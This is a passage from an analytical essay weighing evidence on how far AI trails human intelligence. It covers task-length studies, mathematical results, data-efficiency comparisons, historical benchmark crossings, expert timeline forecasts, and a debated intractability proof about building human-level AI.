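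The gap can't be put down to reliability alone, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. A person familiar with a company's code might finish in 15 minutes what would take METR's newcomers two hours, so task lengths on the two scales aren't directly comparable. A human success rate would also help, since colleagues misread requests and hand in work that fails too, but OpenAI's headline figures compare agents with the time people need, not with how often people succeed. Still, an agent that fails at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks needs someone to check its work, and few employers would accept that for long from an experienced researcher.

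### Depth in mathematics

The case for human superiority has weakened most in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but those problems had known answers. New results are a better test of depth, provided they are really new.

The problems of Paul Erdős show why this needs checking. Erdős, a mathematician, left hundreds of open questions, and Thomas Bloom maintains a public list of them. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems on the list. Bloom replied that the model had found published papers he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but it showed no mathematical depth. Three months later, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved another problem, number 728, more or less autonomously, and this time no earlier solution was known.

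OpenAI has since made much larger claims. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of geometric objects. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

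A Lean check is very strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, and specialists have to decide whether the result matters. We also can't infer the success rate from the number of manuscripts without knowing how many problems the model attempted. These are reasons for caution about individual results, but they do little to support the general claim that machines lack depth in mathematics, since most professional mathematicians will never prove anything about the zeta function.

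Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which questions to ask and invent the concepts needed to ask them. If the standard is the few people who founded new fields, a long list of solved problems does not settle whether machines have met it. Kersting applied this standard to music, with Wagner as the example, and it excludes nearly everyone.

### Depth in open-ended research

Results are much weaker where success cannot be checked automatically. In two case studies published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

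Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers who have answered a question themselves may be hard to satisfy with a different answer. NeurIPS also rejects most papers that people submit. The pattern is still informative, because the agents succeeded at the work a program can test and failed at the work that requires judgment.

METR found a similar split when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models continued to improve rapidly on coding and similar tasks, but they did worse than people on a new task, scoring philosophical arguments. Another new task was to design an evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

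Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, probably explains much of the difference. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems and let a computer mark the answers, but nobody could mark that many research plans, and it may take years to learn whether a plan was good. This is some reason to expect models' judgment to improve more slowly than their mathematics, but not to expect that it will never improve.

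The best evidence for the other side comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

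It is hard to know how much weight this deserves. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders mostly cannot assess their data. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. If the report is accurate, the models make human researchers much faster. Those researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant, so the finding is compatible with the failures in the open-ended trials.

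### Words heard and words read

Kersting's 2018 list of open problems included learning from less data. Measured by raw word count, people learn language from far less data than large language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times what a child hears by 13.

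The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the child and the model do not end up with the same knowledge. Llama 3 could discuss tax law and write software, which few 13-year-olds can. Models can learn grammar from much less text. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning models trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions.

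Children also learn from more than words. In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest language models. By that count children need more data than the models do, but most of those bytes add little because successive moments of sight are nearly identical. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so learning a language does not depend on visual data.

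### What evolution supplied

A stronger objection is that a child does not start from nothing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their competence to their genes rather than to clever learning. Foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. If the human brain evolved to be suited to learning language and handling objects, a comparison of lifetime data leaves out hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A language model starts with random numbers, so its training has to supply what people inherit as well as what they learn in childhood.

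The size of the genome limits this objection. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which at two bits each amount to 750 megabytes. Llama 3's training text would fill about 60 terabytes, some 80,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have given people a comparable store of information. It could have given them a good way of learning and some useful assumptions about space, objects and other people, and these may be what the models lack.

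Whether the comparison is fair also depends on its purpose. We have to count evolution's contribution if we want to explain why people learn so well, but not if we want to decide whether a machine can take over a job. An employer wants to know how much experience a trained system needs to learn something new, compared with an adult, which ARC-AGI-3 tests directly.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

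A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of coloured shapes and a few possible actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. ARC Prize breaks the challenge into four parts. The player must explore, because little information is available before they act. From the results, they must work out the rules well enough to predict what will happen next, and infer the goal. They can then plan a route to that goal, correcting the plan when something unexpected happens.

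The score depends on actions because they measure experience. If the median successful person finishes a level in 40 actions and a model takes 400, the model may have won by trying nearly everything. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep an advantage in efficiency even if machines solved the games. Astra at its maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called this learning efficiency part of a "meaningful step change".

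Those figures come from the more generous of ARC Prize's two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. Unlike the standard harness, this one, the Provider Adapter, preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to make them fit. Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that this memory made most of the difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
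|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra scored much higher when it reasoned more. With the Provider Adapter, it scored almost perfectly even at low effort. In the games it solved with both setups, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Most likely, Astra could work out the rules with either setup but had to keep working them out again when it lacked its earlier reasoning. The two memory features changed together, so we can't tell from the scores which mattered more.

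Neither harness puts Astra in quite the same position as a person. The Provider Adapter comes closer to human memory, but it still let Astra keep precise notes in its own shorthand, including coordinates and planned moves, while the human testers had no scratch pad. The score also excludes the computing cost, which was about $18,800 for the run that reached 99.9%.

Prior knowledge is a harder problem, because Chollet's measure of intelligence discounts skill that comes from preparation, and a developer could prepare a model with thousands of similar games. Astra may have learned each new game quickly partly because it had already seen many like it. People also bring a lifetime of games to the test, so the result still has some value, but we can't tell from the number of actions whether a player learns better or was better prepared.

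### Where people still lead

It is therefore no longer safe to say in general that people learn from far less data than AI models do. This is still true for the total amount of text, and probably for physical skills, since a teenager learns to drive in dozens of hours. It no longer holds for small, closed games of the kind ARC Prize built to expose the difference. Because those games end within a session, Astra's result doesn't show whether a model can keep learning for months on the job, as a new employee does. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and even Astra struggled to build on its own earlier thinking in the standard harness.

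Depth in mathematics is now the weakest support for Kersting's claim. Humans lead most clearly in long, untidy work whose results nobody can check quickly, where reliability and judgment are hard to separate. A fallible model can still produce a valid proof if it can test its answers and discard the many wrong ones. Without such a test, it has to recognise bad ideas unaided, and the agents in the open-ended trials did not do this well enough to satisfy the researchers who judged them. Premise 4 of the reconstructed argument is therefore still plausible for the quality of long, hard-to-check work, but "outstanding" human performance at exams, proofs and puzzles no longer supports it.

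## How long machines take to pass human performance

If people still lead machines in long tasks that nobody can check quickly, that lead might last two years or fifty. Kersting's "a long time" depends on an assumption about how fast machines improve. Historical records show how long machines took to cross the range of human performance in a few tasks, and forecasters have estimated when they will do so in the rest.

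### From beginner to champion

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that chess programs took 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. The period starts in 1957 with a program rated about 800 on the Elo scale, where a bigger gap between two players means more wins for the stronger one. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, a rating no person had achieved by 2020. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player.

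AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the crossing from 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook became world champion. Chinook's opponent, Marion Tinsley, had withdrawn with cancer after six draws, and the program never beat him, so 1994 may be slightly too early. In Go, programs had passed beginners by 1987 and passed the best player in 2017, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Programs crossed the human range much faster on ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

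| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | Over 30 |
| Naming photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The video game StarCraft falls in between. AI Impacts (2020) puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about twenty years.

The three-year figure is based on the least human data. The beginner level is the median score of five people, the researchers and some friends, which was 81% correct. The top level is the 94.9% scored by one practised annotator. Networks scored 84.7% in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015. Nobody sorts photographs for a career, so this test has no equivalent of a grandmaster. If it had one, the human range would be wider and networks would probably have taken longer to cross it.

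Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed people. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. The early ratings have no clear source, though, and the later ones come mostly from games between programs.

The table also omits every crossing that machines have not finished. Suppose two tasks take 20 years each and two take 80. After 40 years, the table would include only the two quick ones, and crossings would seem to take 20 years. Cooking cannot appear in the table yet, because robots had barely begun to learn it at the start of 2026. Even completed crossings can be hard to date. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers tested some programs only against experts.

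### Whether the human range is wide or narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Human brains differ far less from one another than from the brains of other animals, so a machine that took decades to reach the level of a dull person might overtake the most intelligent person soon afterwards.

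Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, rejects the inference from similar brains. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars built to one design, some very fast and others barely moving because something is broken. A mechanic could fix a slow one in an afternoon, but someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour would need much longer to match the fast ones. Clever people may likewise have the same design as everyone else, with fewer faults. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain.

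That removes an argument for a narrow range but doesn't prove that the range is wide. Differences in performance are better evidence of a wide range. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in which a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum post, claims that the median practitioner is often closer to a beginner than to the best. Machines spent decades on chess and Go, which is also consistent with a wide range, though AI Impacts concedes that board games may be unusual.

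In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander found the histories convincing and added the case of driving. Self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best, although one might expect people to drive about equally well, since evolution equipped everybody to see objects and steer around them. Waymo's later crash figures suggest that its cars became safer than the typical driver where they operate within about eight years of his essay.

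Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object that both sides treat intelligence as a single scale. If they are right, the range of human performance can be wide in chess and narrow in labeling photographs, and we can't infer much from either range about the other abilities that AGI requires.

Machines can also cross a wide range of human performance quickly when developers have more computing power and better algorithms. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Over the 49 years machines took to cross the human range in chess, it grew roughly 400 million-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together now raise "effective compute" about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same increase would take less than nine years. The comparison is crude, because chess programmers improved their algorithms too, and spending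 cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. But it is a good reason not to assume that machines will take 49 years to cross the human range in other tasks.

### The short lives of hard tests

Machines have mastered recent tests much faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The sets differ because Epoch had found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors cannot explain most of the rise. If they were spread evenly and made every affected problem unsolvable, a perfect model would still have scored about 58% on the old set.

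ARC-AGI-3 stayed hard for an even shorter time. According to ARC Prize, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up six months later.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, looked for cases of machines passing human performance that outsiders had checked or that used new questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, but they needed days of computing and experts to translate the problems into formal language. A year later, its system earned 35 points working in ordinary language within the human time limit. Margondai and colleagues conclude that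 machines have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years.

These intervals are not directly comparable with those in the table, because they start at "well below expert", which comes later than "beginner". They still look shorter, since the last 500 points of the chess range took nearly 12 years at the average pace. Part of the difference comes from how people choose tests. Designers want questions that today's models get wrong, that a computer can mark, and that are not so hard that every model scores zero for years. Such questions are likely to be among the next that machines learn to answer.

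A test can also stop being useful before machines are any good at it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that 29 of 60 text benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Benchmarks that experts had compiled lasted longer, but keeping the questions secret made little difference. By "saturated" they mean that a test no longer reliably separates the best models. Their index is

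exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears into the noise.

Suppose a test has 400 questions, and the best model gets 10% right and the fifth-best 8%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, as the effective sample size, which makes the standard error about 9 percentage points. R, the gap between the two scores divided by that error, is 0.22. This gives a saturation index of 0.95, in their highest band, although every model fails at least nine questions in ten. They call this stagnation if the models have not reached the test's real ceiling, but admit that it is often hard to tell whether they have. Saturation on 29 benchmarks therefore does not show that machines have matched 29 human abilities.

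### What a passed test leaves open

A model can also pass a test by remembering the answers, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair real software, and Margondai and colleagues cite evidence that models can often name the faulty file from the description of the problem alone. Models do this far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they saw the answers in training. Errors in the tests also distort scores. The answer key for MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, has errors for 6.5% of the questions.

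Tests also leave out much of what a job involves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites RE-Bench, whose machine-learning tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback. But researchers in a company have to choose between research directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for an experiment to finish. The paper still considers it "fairly likely" that AI will equal the best human researchers within years, because companies have strong reasons to close the gap.

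OpenAI built GDPval, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, to test models on tasks closer to real work. According to Margondai and colleagues, experienced professionals judged the best model of 2025 to be as good as a human expert, or better, on just under half of the tasks, about three times the share for the previous year's models. But the judges often disagreed, and somebody had to write clear instructions for each task.

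*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found slower progress on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. Experienced workers judged whether the models' results were good enough to use. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. By comparison, FrontierMath scores rose by more than 90 points in a similar period. Mertens and colleagues describe a "rising tide", a steady improvement across many tasks rather than a sudden jump in a few. If it continues, models will succeed 88 to 97% of the time on most such tasks by 2030, though only at "minimally sufficient quality".

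That pace falls between a sudden arrival and a long wait, at least for written work. The evidence leaves out physical jobs, and acceptable work is a lower standard than the "quality" Kersting had in mind.

### Predictions that failed

The best-known failed predictions were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy in 1968 that a program would beat him by 1978. Levy won the bet, although the program CHESS 4.7 won one game against him and drew another (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The computer Deep Thought finally beat him in 1989. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would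 be better than radiologists within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

Experts have also been too cautious. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can be, and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the Millennium problems. If mathematicians accept OpenAI's proof as a solution, it will have come 24 years before the survey's median date.

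The forecast about theorems is harder to score. It concerned machines that routinely prove theorems and choose which ones to prove, and a few successes don't show that machines can do this. An early result also doesn't refute a forecast that allowed some chance of it. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half of such events should happen before their median dates.

We remember these predictions because they were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts err or in which direction. But they are a reason not to treat confidence as evidence, even when it comes from someone like Simon, who knew more about AI in 1965 than almost anyone else.

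Surveys since 2016 do not show human-level AI staying a fixed number of years away, as critics sometimes complain it does. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance of it by 2061, 45 years ahead, while those surveyed in late 2024 gave an even chance by 2042, 18 years ahead. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, whose respondents had already given dates between 2040 and 2050, but for the easier standard of machines that do most professions as well as a typical person.

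### Present forecasts

Current forecasts range from 2027 to beyond 2050, partly because they predict different events. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the AI Impacts survey that appeared in September. The forecasts here from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, date from July 2026. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once led MIT's AI laboratory, posts dated predictions on his website.

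| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI rapidly improves itself (an "intelligence explosion") | 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First "general" AI | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| FRI expert panel | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
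| Brooks | A robot understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

FRI's median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% at a later date. The panel's superforecasters gave 2047 under the same condition.

Members of the panel disagree widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them thought in 2025 that AI had at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, reported an average chance of 23% that progress by 2030 would be "rapid", with AI doing years of research in weeks. A reader argued that the post had misreported the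 answers to this question, so the 23% figure may be unreliable.

Metaculus defines its events by lists of tests. For "weakly general" AI, one system must pass a Turing-style chat test, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. For the stronger version, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and assemble a model car from its instructions. These standards are much lower than FRI's, since building a model car would not persuade an employer to replace its workforce with machines.

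The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved them slightly earlier. The November update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), says in its title that the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 After All". Revising a forecast as evidence arrives is sensible, but shifts of several years within twelve months suggest that no single edition deserves much confidence.

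Its milestone for coding is also unusual, because an "Automated Coder" exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point long before a machine could bake, look after a child or do most other jobs. The fast forecasts assume that AI will then speed up AI research, including research on whatever is still missing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that even full automation of this research within a few years should be taken seriously. If that happened, the decades in the chess table would be a poor guide. Researchers disagree about how likely it is. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, in which those at universities were more sceptical of explosive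 growth than those at the leading companies.

In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no robot would be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that one with a six-year-old's understanding of people would not arrive until after 2049, beyond his lifetime. To his credit, he named dates, which Kersting did not. But a machine could outperform professionals in every office job and still fall short of what Brooks described, so his dates are compatible with even the early ones in the table.

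### Every task and every job

The AI Impacts survey best shows that the wording of a question affects the forecast date. Respondents gave an even chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2042. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, they gave a date of 2098, 56 years later.

The answers make little sense if taken literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. According to AI Impacts, both questions also concern what machines could do. It defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Laws, habits and slow employers should therefore not affect either date.

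The two questions went to different participants, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But a difference of 56 years is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. The survey team does not know the reason. Perhaps researchers asked about "every task" think of the tasks on which they test their systems, while those asked about "every occupation" think of nurses, priests and plumbers. If so, the later date may reflect more of the diversity that Kersting mentioned.

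Reports usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the two sets of answers. A reanalysis of the 2023 survey did this and found a median of 2073, compared with 2047 from the question about tasks alone, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the answers avoids favouring one wording, but it doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate, since the two sets are inconsistent.

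The survey also has a limited sample. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, of whom 1,580 remained in the analysis. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, which may make the forecast dates too late. People who expect little from AI may be less likely to make a career of it, which would make the dates too early. Respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the results that have moved recent forecasts earlier.

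### Doubt about one method

The AAAI survey that Barfield cited is better evidence about methods than about dates. In the association's 2025 report on the future of AI research, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive by some other route.

Suppose a researcher thinks scaling has a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and that, if it fails, there is a 40% chance someone will find another way by then. The overall chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. The researcher would answer "unlikely" to the AAAI question and still think AGI by 2040 slightly more likely than not.

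Some researchers seem to believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. In the poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years, a total of 66%. The two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must belong to both. The poll was small and its definition of AGI covered only intellectual tasks, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

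What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. Companies now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which was a minor part of building language models in 2022. Even if a respondent was right that enlarging the models of that year would not be enough, a company could still reach AGI by adding one technique after another.

None of this makes a short wait likely either. Nobody can predict when the missing discovery will come, and it might take decades. Kersting's objections to ever bigger models support the estimate of "a long time" only if the other approaches, including his own cluster's, are slow too.

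## Whether matching human intelligence may be impossible

Kersting allowed, with the words "if ever", that AI might never match human intelligence, and a few researchers argue that it cannot. The most precise argument of this kind is a theorem from a team led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a mind only superficially.

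### What "intractable" means

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. An intractable problem may have a solution, but the number of steps needed to find it soon becomes impractically large as the problem grows.

Suppose a situation consists of *n* yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining and whether the other person is angry. Ten facts allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, situations, and each extra fact doubles that number. The table compares a method that takes *n*³ steps with one that examines every possible situation, on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

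| Facts | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer hardly helps with exhaustive search. One that is a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time.

### The theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, coded as a string of bits, with something a person might do in it. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, and they contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program under a set length that behaves roughly as people do.

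The authors also assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. They accept that a computer could think, but deny that anyone could find the right program in a realistic amount of time.

"Roughly as people do" is an extremely low standard here. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 50 of which would be human-like in a given situation. A program that picks at random is right 5% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a "non-negligible" margin, which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d*, where *n* is the size of a situation in bits and *d* is fixed. With 100-bit situations and a margin of 1/*n*², a program that is right 5.01% of the time would pass. Her method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

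The proof connects this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle consists of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to work out which.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. We could give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best result. The method will very probably find a program that beats the coin if a perfect program exists, but it can't if no good program exists. It would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts a result the authors take from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

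Hirahara's result assumes that no fast method exists for solving NP-hard problems, even one that makes random choices. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Drawing up a timetable without clashes is an example, since a clash is easy to spot even if a good timetable is hard to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give us fast methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The assumption is reasonable, and critics of the theorem have concentrated on a different step.

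### Guerzhoy's reply

The weak step in the proof is the move from human behaviour to the Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves write has "no special connection to human cognition". Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that this invalidates the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe the task using a symbol for the pattern of situations and behaviours found in people, then use the same symbol in the proof for any pattern that a fast program could generate.

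A method could learn the human pattern and fail on the puzzle, because human behaviour is full of structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, and photographs of the world have regularities that random dots lack. If we instead require Dr Ingenia's method to work on every pattern, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

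Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "AGI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, although neural networks learned to do it well in the 2010s. To address the possible objection that those networks succeeded at an intractable task by luck, he adds a task that is certainly easy, telling dark images from bright ones. The proof would show that this task is intractable as well.

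He explains the error by comparing the problem to logic puzzles. No one knows a fast way to decide, for every list of logical conditions, whether all of them can hold at once. But if each condition involves only two facts, a computer can decide quickly. Showing that some lists are hard therefore doesn't show that a particular list is. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

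They also call their idealised task a lower bound, meaning that the real task must be harder still. That would follow if their idealisations only made Dr Ingenia's work easier. Perfect data and a very low standard do make it easier, but her method must also cope with patterns no human would produce, which may make her work much harder.

### Attempts to save the theorem

A defender of the theorem could say that it does restrict the patterns to those a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes too little. It still allows data from cryptographic functions, which scramble their input and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such data.

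A better defence appeals to how general human intelligence is. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that people can apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems and can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, some human behaviour would be as hard to learn as the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every procedure in their heads, since working memory is small. Learning may become easy if they write down the intermediate steps and the data include them. Without those steps in the data, the task can become unnatural, like predicting messages in a secret code without the key.

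Another difficulty with this defence is that a person who saw only the inputs and outputs of a cryptographic function could not work out the rule either, so a machine that failed to learn it from examples would not fall below the human standard. People can apply the rule once somebody explains it, but so can a computer. LeCun's view that people are specialised also counts against the defence, because specialised behaviour has more structure for a learner to find.

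Guerzhoy adds that real learning systems have built-in biases toward some patterns over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to images. The proof covers every method, whatever its biases, so he doesn't consider this a flaw in it. But he thinks it makes the proof harder to repair, because a method with the right biases might learn human behaviour quickly even if a blind search would take far too long. Perhaps nobody will find those biases, but no theorem rules out finding them.

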